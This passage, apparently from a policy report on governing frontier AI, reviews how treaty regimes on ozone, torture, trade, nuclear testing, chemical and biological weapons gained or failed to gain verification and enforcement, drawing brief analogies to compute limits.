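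The parties responded in December 1995 with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. It allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrial-country parties within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, as long as Russia prevented resale elsewhere. It implicitly barred exports to other industrial countries, though the wording left room for dispute. It also recommended international aid, provided Russia reported annually and settled any questions with the Implementation Committee. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, by established practice, a decision with one dissenter still counted as a consensus. The parties had adopted a decision this way only once before, over a technical objection from Japan.

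Russia was not eligible for the protocol's fund, so most of the money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund whose projects the World Bank helps run. The Facility released grants in stages and sought the committee's approval before continuing. Werksman expected this money to matter more to Russia than the vague trade restrictions.

At first the results were mixed. Russian CFC consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) explains that customers had little reason to switch as long as Russian plants sold cheap CFCs. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to help close the plants, as edie reported in *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*. The producers received the money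 only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

Russia's production roughly doubled between 1998 and 2000, according to the World Bank, and the country missed its agreed targets for 1999 and 2000. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia then stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* used data for 2001 to confirm that Russia had ended both production and consumption of the chemicals covered by the 1987 and 1990 rules.

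Russia finished about five years late, roughly the extension that the parties had refused to grant formally. The management school's diagnosis fits, since Russia lacked money and working institutions and never rejected the treaty's aims. But the parties also restricted exports and donors could withhold payment, so the remedy went beyond advice. The regime was not responsible for the whole decline, because the World Bank found that industrial restructuring had already put some large CFC users out of business.

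### Why the ozone regime hardened

Scientific evidence explains the later steps better than the first. British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. In September 1987 scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole, so the negotiators in Montreal acted largely on a forecast. A large international panel confirmed the role of CFCs in March 1988, in time for the much deeper cuts of 1990 and 1992.

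When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, many uses of CFCs had no good replacement on the market. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop some in about five years if regulation created the demand. The protocol's limits helped bring about the substitutes. Once companies had them, compliance became much easier, and Victor notes that most industrial countries phased out the main chemicals faster than the protocol required. Barrett's doubt about how much the treaty changed applies most strongly to these countries. Russia, which could not yet make the substitutes itself, was late to comply.

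The timing of the first limits fits industry's interests well. American producers already faced a spray ban, and a lawsuit by an environmental group was pushing their government towards more rules. In 1986 their trade association backed international limits, which would also bind European competitors. But producers had no obvious stake in the compliance procedure.

American leadership was also stronger on the cuts than on the fund or the compliance procedure. The United States asked for cuts of up to 95 percent, and the 50 percent cut was a compromise with the European Community. In 1990 it at first opposed new money for the fund. By then Australia and several European governments were doing most of the work on the compliance procedure.

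The trade measures mainly help to explain who joined. Victor attributes the large membership among developing countries to both the trade threat and the fund, whose effects are hard to separate. The trade limits had been in the text since 1987, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the fund. This suggests that the threat alone was not enough for them, although they may have been waiting to see whether the parties would carry it out.

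In the most plausible account, American pressure and the changed position of American producers made the first limits possible. Better evidence and cheaper substitutes then allowed governments to tighten them, and trade limits and funding led most of the remaining countries to join. On this account, the Vienna Convention helped by keeping negotiations going, but its vague duties put little pressure on governments.

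### The ozone regime in 2026

The parties have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. If current controls remain in place, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, according to UN assessments that Perfil cites in *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*.

The Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons needed ratification because those chemicals were not on the list. By September 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had joined it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's technical panel put the fund's needs for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s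 emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That was down from $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

Verification remains weak because the system relies on governments' own reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although no party had reported new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. A similar gap between reported and measured emissions now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and KT Press has reported calls for better monitoring.

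### Hazardous chemicals: 21 years without a compliance committee

In the 1980s companies in industrial countries were exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned. Developing countries and campaigners such as the Pesticide Action Network wanted importing governments to have the right to refuse them. In 1989 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Environment Programme added a procedure for prior informed consent to their voluntary codes. A government that banned a chemical notified the UN secretariat, which sent information about it to other governments. Each could then say whether it would accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to make their companies comply. The procedure created no legal duty, and nobody could act against an exporter that ignored a refusal.

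The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro asked governments to consider a binding version. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, and it entered into force in February 2004. In the meantime they followed the new procedure voluntarily, so many already had offices and routines in place when it became law. The convention requires exporting parties to make companies respect each importing country's decisions on chemical imports, but it does not ban any chemicals.

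Like the Montreal Protocol, the Rotterdam Convention left compliance for later. Montreal's parties had to take up the matter at their first meeting, and they had an interim committee three years after signing. It took 21 years under the Rotterdam Convention, which required the parties to act "as soon as practicable". From 2004 onwards, they discussed a committee at successive conferences but failed to reach consensus, partly because they disagreed over who could bring a case and how the committee would make decisions. In 2019 supporters proposed the committee as a new annex to the convention, which a three-quarters majority could adopt, and won by 120 votes to 6.

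The move from consensus to a vote was probably the decisive change, since much of the draft had been under discussion for years. The delay probably arose because any government could block agreement without losing anything. Demanding rules are a less likely cause, since the convention requires much less of its parties than the ozone treaty does.

The annex took effect in November 2020, and parties that objected could opt out. The committee has 15 members and a mandate to help. It can advise a government that has problems and recommend that the conference express concern or publicise a breach, but it cannot restrict trade. It has no influence over which chemicals the convention covers. Those decisions still require consensus, and a few governments have used this rule since 2006 to keep out chrysotile asbestos, including at the 2025 conference.

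### Torture: from condemnation to prison visits

The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against torture in December 1975. Amnesty International had been campaigning against it since 1972, and reports of torture in Chile after the 1973 coup gave the campaign urgency. The declaration defined torture and called on states to make it a crime and investigate complaints. It was not legally binding and did not set up a body to monitor states.

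Two years later the Assembly asked the UN Commission on Human Rights to draft a convention in light of the declaration's principles. Sweden submitted a draft in 1978 that reused much of the declaration's content. This is fairly good evidence that the non-binding declaration helped, since negotiators could start from language the Assembly had already approved.

Governments adopted the UN Convention against Torture in December 1984, and it took effect in June 1987. A party must make torture a crime and must either prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory, wherever the torture took place. In 1999 British judges relied on the convention when they ruled that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after the convention became binding on the states concerned.

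The convention also created the Committee against Torture, made up of ten independent experts who review governments' reports. Its stronger powers depend on consent. The committee can hear complaints from individuals only if the state has separately accepted that power. It can start an inquiry into systematic torture unless the state opted out when it joined. The opt-out was a compromise that secured support from the Soviet bloc and other governments that opposed compulsory inquiries.

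None of this allowed inspectors to visit prisons unannounced. In the 1970s the Swiss banker Jean-Jacques Gautier had proposed a system of visits, modelled on those the International Committee of the Red Cross made to prisoners of war. Costa Rica submitted a draft to the UN in 1980 but asked governments not to consider it until they had finished the convention. The Council of Europe adopted the idea in a regional treaty in 1987, and its inspectors were soon visiting police stations and prisons. The treaty followed the small-group route that Abbott and Snidal describe.

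The UN talks on visits to places of detention began in 1992 and took ten years. Several governments wanted a right to refuse each visit, which would have defeated the purpose. In December 2002 the General Assembly adopted the optional protocol by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Since 2006 a UN subcommittee has been able to visit any place of detention in a state that has joined. Each of these states must also set up its own independent inspectors. The subcommittee's reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them or refuses to cooperate.

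More than 170 states have joined the convention, but only a little over half of them have joined the protocol. When a government blocks access, the subcommittee's main response is to suspend its visit, as it did in Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Rwanda and Australia. The protocol gets inspectors into some prisons, but the states that most fear inspection can stay out. Statistical studies disagree about whether joining reduces torture.

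Human rights law as a whole has followed this pattern more slowly. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 but did not finish its two binding covenants until 1966, and the covenants entered into force ten years later. Individual complaints to the committee that oversees civil and political rights again required a separate protocol.

### Trade: the veto that moved

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments signed in 1947, contained binding ceilings on tariffs from the start and let the members authorise an injured country to withdraw its own concessions. It shows how enforcement can grow in a regime that already has binding rules, but is weaker evidence about what happens to a declaration that has none.

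The agreement had no court. From the 1950s, panels of experts ruled on disputes, but members adopted the panels' reports by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. A government facing a complaint could also delay the creation of a panel. Governments used the veto less than one might expect, and the legal scholar Robert Hudec found that about nine in ten valid complaints up to 1989 ended in at least partial success. But governments may have avoided bringing cases they expected an opponent to block.

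By the 1980s, governments were blocking rulings more often, and the United States had started to threaten trading partners with sanctions under its own law. It wanted rulings that the losing side could not block. Many other governments wanted to restrain the United States from acting alone, so they accepted stronger rulings in return for a rule that members take their disputes to the common system. This bargain became part of the Uruguay Round, trade talks held from 1986 to 1994 in which governments had to accept nearly all the results together.

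The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the old arrangement on 1 January 1995. Members now adopt a panel report unless all of them, including the country that won the case, agree to reject it. Because governments were giving up their veto, they also created an Appellate Body of seven judges to correct legal mistakes. Werksman compares this change with the ozone parties' decision to override Russia later that year, and notes that other regimes had needed decades to reach such a step.

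The system was soon busy, and most losing governments changed the measure at issue, sometimes after long delays. After the reform, a single government could no longer stop members from setting up a panel, adopting a ruling or authorising retaliation, but it could still veto the appointment of judges. The United States complained under several presidents that the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate and created obligations that members had never accepted, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. On 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, two short of the three needed to hear an appeal.

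Panels still hear cases. A government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal effect and largely restores the old veto. Since 2020 the European Union, China and a growing number of other members have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration instead. The agreement binds only the members that have joined, and the United States has not joined.

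## Case histories: arms agreements that gained verification later

Arms agreements resemble a limit on frontier AI more closely than ozone or trade rules do, because each government restricts a technology that it might want to use against a rival. In the four cases in the table, governments accepted a rule first and added verification, or adequate verification, years later. In a fifth case, the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, a monitoring network operates although the treaty has never entered into force. As with the ozone and trade cases, the selection is limited because it includes only agreements that gained verification.

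| Earlier text | Later verification | Years between | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Protocol in force, 1990 | 16 | New Soviet leadership, then joint trials |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | 11 | New Soviet leadership |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 29 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
| Geneva Protocol on poison gas, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 68 | End of the Cold War |

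### A limit on the size of nuclear tests

The 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resisted the on-site inspections that a full ban seemed to need. In March 1974 Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, agreed in principle to ban tests above a certain yield, the energy an explosion releases. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that negotiators in Moscow then wrote the treaty in five weeks to have it ready for a summit. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July. It limited tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

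Verification probably had little to do with the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger raised the offer overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) adds in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* that missiles with several warheads had greatly reduced the need for very large tests, and that both governments wanted an agreement for political reasons.

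The limit also did not take effect until 1976, and both countries were free to test larger warheads before then. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had produced enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles, and that he assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. The treaty was therefore fairly shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard. A compute threshold with a two-year delay would give AI developers a similar chance to finish their largest training runs before it applied.

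The negotiators did solve one definitional problem. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for excavation and for putting out gas fires, and nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. A companion treaty of 1976 classified explosions by location, counting any at a declared test site as a weapons test and any elsewhere as peaceful. Peaceful explosions had the same 150-kiloton limit, with inspectors on site for large groups of them.

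### How to measure an explosion from another continent

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the earth, and seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record them. Analysts turn the height of the waves into a magnitude, m, and average it over many stations. They then estimate the yield in kilotons, q, from a formula of this kind:

m = a + b·log₁₀ q + c

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, while c corrects for the rock under a particular test site. Solving for the yield gives

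q = 10^((m − a − c)/b).

The American constants came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakens them less, so the same explosion looks bigger there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

Because c is in the exponent, a small error in it produces a large error in the yield. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.75 and the correct value of c for the Soviet site is 0.35 (the United States kept its own figures secret). A 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 440 kilotons with no correction, and about 260 with half the correction. In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force's monitoring centre made a similar mistake. It agreed that the Soviet estimates needed correcting,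 but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests.

Estimates of a test's yield also vary at random. In 1974 American officials put this uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In the 1980s the Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and a government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both measure 150 or below is less than one in 1,600. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the uncertainty because they expected to detect a series of large tests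 and thought a single one would bring little military advantage.

Better data would have reduced both kinds of error. Explosions of known yield at the Soviet sites would have shown how large the correction should be. Analysts could also reduce random error by combining estimates from several types of wave, because their random errors are independent. Combining n methods that each have an uncertainty factor of K gives a factor of K^(1/√n), so a factor of 2 falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. But some of these waves are weak, and measuring them well required stations inside the Soviet Union.

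### Why the treaty waited until 1990

The 1974 treaty already contained a remedy. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area of its test sites, along with data on the rock. But this exchange would happen only on ratification, and several senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. From 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit anyway, but they still lacked the data needed to check it. If the exchange had begun at signature, much of the dispute might never have arisen.

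Few people in Washington wanted the treaty for its own sake. Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he preferred a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the more limited treaty. Ronald Reagan opposed a complete ban. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although van der Vink and Paine say that all the measurements were consistent with yields of 150 kilotons or less. Sykes (1987) also concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields. Ifft, more cautiously, writes that nobody outside Russia knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and that it isn't clear how often the United States did so by accident.

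Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over measurement was mostly a way to delay a complete ban. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was placing its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But some of their evidence comes from the other side. A Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed long discussions of monitoring methods because these held off demands for a complete ban. The White House also complained that seismologists had no data from the Soviet Union, while rejecting a plan for 12 American stations there that Moscow seemed willing to accept.

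The obstacle began to ease after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He stopped Soviet tests for 19 months and pressed the United States to join him. In 1986 Reagan offered instead to negotiate further limits step by step if the two countries first fixed the verification of the threshold treaty. Gorbachev agreed.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan's officials wanted a method called CORRTEX. Before a test, a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. The faster the shock wave travels, the larger the explosion. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within about 30 percent, but this depended on careful drilling. Near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between cable and device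 could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

American and Soviet weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987 and planned a trial of each side's methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement for the trial at the Moscow summit in May 1988. A few weeks later, 34 American technicians were working at the Soviet test site, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

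The trials did not show that CORRTEX was the better method. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. American officials said the test had been below the limit, and a reading of 163 was well within CORRTEX's margin of error. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that seismic methods, once calibrated, would be about as accurate.

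The argument ended mainly because the trials gave each side something it needed. The Soviet Union supplied the yields of five earlier tests, so American analysts no longer had to guess the correction for Soviet rock. The Reagan administration got the method it had demanded, which removed its main objection to the treaty. Crews had also practised working at each other's most secret sites, which made it easier to write rules for routine work there. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the procedures.

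The resulting protocol required notice of every test. It let each country use the cable method on tests above 50 kilotons, send inspectors to tests above 35, and record specified tests at three seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, so American teams never monitored a Soviet test under the protocol. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

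Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the episode as an example of rivals cooperating on verification, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what China and the United States could check together. The 1988 trials support the idea that joint experiments can help once both leaders want an agreement, but they give little reason to think that experiments can make leaders want one. CORRTEX also worked only for tests announced in advance, because it required drilling a hole beforehand. Similarly, measuring the computing at a declared data centre would reveal nothing about an undeclared one.

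### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The non-binding Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 included confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or data exchange that make behaviour more predictable without limiting it. Its 35 signatories promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Notice of smaller exercises and invitations to foreign observers were voluntary. In the Soviet Union, the measures applied only within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

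The Final Act also called for regular follow-up meetings. At the Madrid meeting, from 1980 to 1983, governments agreed to hold a special conference on measures that would be politically binding and verifiable and would apply as far east as the Urals. It opened in Stockholm in January 1984, soon after Soviet negotiators had walked out of other arms talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt the general declarations the Soviet bloc wanted or the detailed notices and inspections NATO had proposed.

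Gorbachev broke the deadlock in January 1986 by agreeing to postpone the question of naval exercises (Los Angeles Times, 1986). His government then accepted a yearly calendar of manoeuvres and, in late summer, inspections. The Soviet ambassador said his country would have to accept inspections until it had used up its quota, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*. Better technology cannot explain the change, because the inspectors were to bring maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, likewise places the Soviet concessions after Gorbachev took office.

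Delegates adopted the Stockholm Document on 22 September 1986. It required states to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to those above 17,000 troops. It barred exercises with more than 75,000 troops unless states had announced them in a notice covering plans up to two years ahead.

Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other government had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. It could not refuse, and a dispute over the reasons for the request could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area by land or air, apart from restricted military sites. The inspecting state sent a report to every participant. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

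The Stockholm Document was only politically binding. It took effect on 1 January 1987 without ratification by any parliament, and the United States inspected a Soviet exercise that August. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions had also provided for inspectors, but it was still unratified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Stockholm Document was the first agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Governments can therefore create a right of inspection without a treaty, if they are willing to use it. The document did not set up a compliance body or any penalties, so diplomats had to handle disputes.

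The measures continue in the Vienna Document, which governments first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011. In January 2022 Russia suspended inspections, officially because of the Covid-19 pandemic, as the German research institute SWP (2025) notes. It invaded Ukraine a month later. Other governments had already seen the Russian troops gathering, but they had lost the right to inspect them when it was most useful. The German Federal Foreign Office says that Russia still blocks the document and that Armenia and Azerbaijan apply only part of it, while many other states still carry out its measures.

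### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The IAEA, founded in 1957, at first inspected only the nuclear plants and materials that a government agreed to place under its supervision, often because a foreign supplier insisted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In practice, inspectors checked the sites and quantities that governments declared. They could discover that declared uranium was missing, but had little chance of finding an undeclared plant.

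Iraq, a party to the treaty, exploited this weakness. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. Within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never visited.

The IAEA's governing board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. The agency requested one in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can conclude with the agency. A state that does so must report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs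 from surfaces. The swabs were a technical advance, since laboratories can find traces of enriched uranium in them long after a room has been cleaned. But the discovery in Iraq came first and gave governments a reason to accept the extra intrusion.

More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force. Because the protocol is voluntary, some important states have not adopted it, including Brazil, which enriches uranium. Iran signed in 2003 and applied it for two periods but never ratified it.

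When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board decides whether the state has failed to comply and can report it to the Security Council. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain, the agency itself cannot impose sanctions. The Council's responses have varied a great deal:

- North Korea: after the board's report in 1993, the Council only urged it to cooperate. A further report in 2003 led to no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.
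- Iran: an exiled opposition group exposed secret sites in 2002, and the board reported Iran in 2006. UN sanctions followed, then a deal in 2015 that limited the programme and widened inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying.
- Syria: the board reported it in 2011 over a reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council did nothing.

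The board again found Iran in breach in June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed enrichment sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. UN sanctions returned in September.

The system for finding and judging breaches has grown stronger since 1991, but the response still depends on the five governments with a veto in the Security Council. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would face a severe version of this problem, because the United States and China host most frontier developers and both hold a veto.

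### Poison gas: from a ban on use to inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many states joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. It provided no way to investigate an alleged attack. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having ratified the protocol. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and although UN investigators confirmed the attacks, the Security Council imposed no sanctions.

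Governments banned biological weapons separately from chemical weapons in 1972, in a treaty that has no inspectors. The chemical weapons talks took another twenty years. Ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients as weapons makers, so a ban on production needed inspections of private industry as well as military sites. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of almost any site at short notice, which the Soviet Union seemed certain to reject. When Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987, some Western governments began to worry about their own secrets. Several countries held trial inspections at home to see how a host could protect sensitive equipment without hiding a violation. The resulting compromise lets the host cover equipment or restrict access, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns by other means.

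States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. It bans possession as well as use. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, now has 193 member states and checks declared stocks and factories. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere. The organisation's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has requested one, partly because governments fear a false accusation or a challenge in return.

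The routine system has achieved more. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared. The system's main weakness is still undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors return.

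The end of the Cold War and the declining value of the weapons made the convention possible. Both superpowers had old stocks that were dangerous to keep, and they could rely on other weapons to deter an attack. Governments that expect frontier AI to become more useful each year have a much stronger reason to resist a similar agreement.

### A test ban with monitors but no legal force

In 1994, with most testing suspended, governments began negotiating the complete ban that the threshold treaty had postponed. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in its annex have ratified it, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) explains. The annex lists 44 countries that had nuclear reactors at the time.

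This rule ensures that no important state can stay outside while the others are bound, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

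The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began building its monitoring system without waiting for it to enter into force. In November 1996 they set up a preparatory commission, which now runs most of a planned network of more than 300 stations. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. All signatories can use the data. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

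The treaty's other verification and enforcement provisions have no legal basis until it enters into force. Until then, signatories cannot demand an on-site inspection after a suspicious event or use the treaty's procedure for judging a breach and bringing it to the United Nations. This matters most for very small tests, because their signals may be ambiguous and inspectors would have to look for evidence on the ground.

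Van der Vink and Paine wrote in 1993 that monitoring was no longer a serious obstacle to a complete ban, and that the main question was whether the United States would stop testing. The United States did stop, but the Senate did not make the ban permanent, despite that restraint and the monitoring network. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

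## Case histories: agreements that never gained enforcement or lost it

The regimes for ozone, trade and nuclear safeguards all became stronger over time, but studying only successes cannot show what caused them. Suppose governments sign 100 weak agreements, 80 of which provide for regular conferences, and a quarter of those with conferences and a quarter of those without later become stronger. A researcher who looks only at the 25 that became stronger will find that 20 of them, or 80 percent, have conferences, and may conclude that conferences help. She would see her mistake if she checked the other 75, because 60 of them, also 80 percent, have conferences.

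Failures help rule out such explanations. The ozone regime began with a framework convention and added limits in a protocol. Governments then used the same design for the climate, with much poorer results. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to stronger inspections, but the discovery of a huge Soviet biological weapons programme did not. The four failures below differ from the successes in many ways, but they can show that a factor was not enough by itself.

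| Agreement | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Draft protocol with visits and investigations, 2001 | US rejection, then the need for consensus |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Binding targets with a penalty, under the Kyoto Protocol | US refusal to join, and easy exit for members |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Permanent forum for talks, agreed in 2025 | Dispute over a treaty, and no trusted way to establish who attacked |
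| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Adopted text, not yet open for signature | Dispute over access to pathogens and vaccines |

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. Britain was already promoting a treaty, and its draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. American and Soviet negotiators dropped that provision. The 1972 convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

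The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the authority to inspect the site. As Wasil and colleagues note, defectors exposed the programme. The first important one reached Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

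The Security Council could order a defeated Iraq to open its sites, but nobody could order Russia to do the same. Russia agreed in 1992 to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits ended within a few years because the three governments could not agree on access to military sites.

Meanwhile, the parties had started a voluntary data exchange. From 1986 they asked one another for yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and defence programmes. For three decades, fewer than half the parties took part in any given year. The Soviet Union sent in reports but left out its weapons work.

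### The protocol that the United States rejected

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the working text was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages, so the chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a 218-page compromise. It would have required governments to declare the facilities most relevant to the convention. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random, followed up doubtful declarations, and investigated suspicious facilities or outbreaks at a party's request.

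*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments active in the talks supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final deal that July. The United States then announced that it could not accept the text even with changes. It also opposed further negotiations of this kind, according to Rissanen's report from Geneva, *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001).

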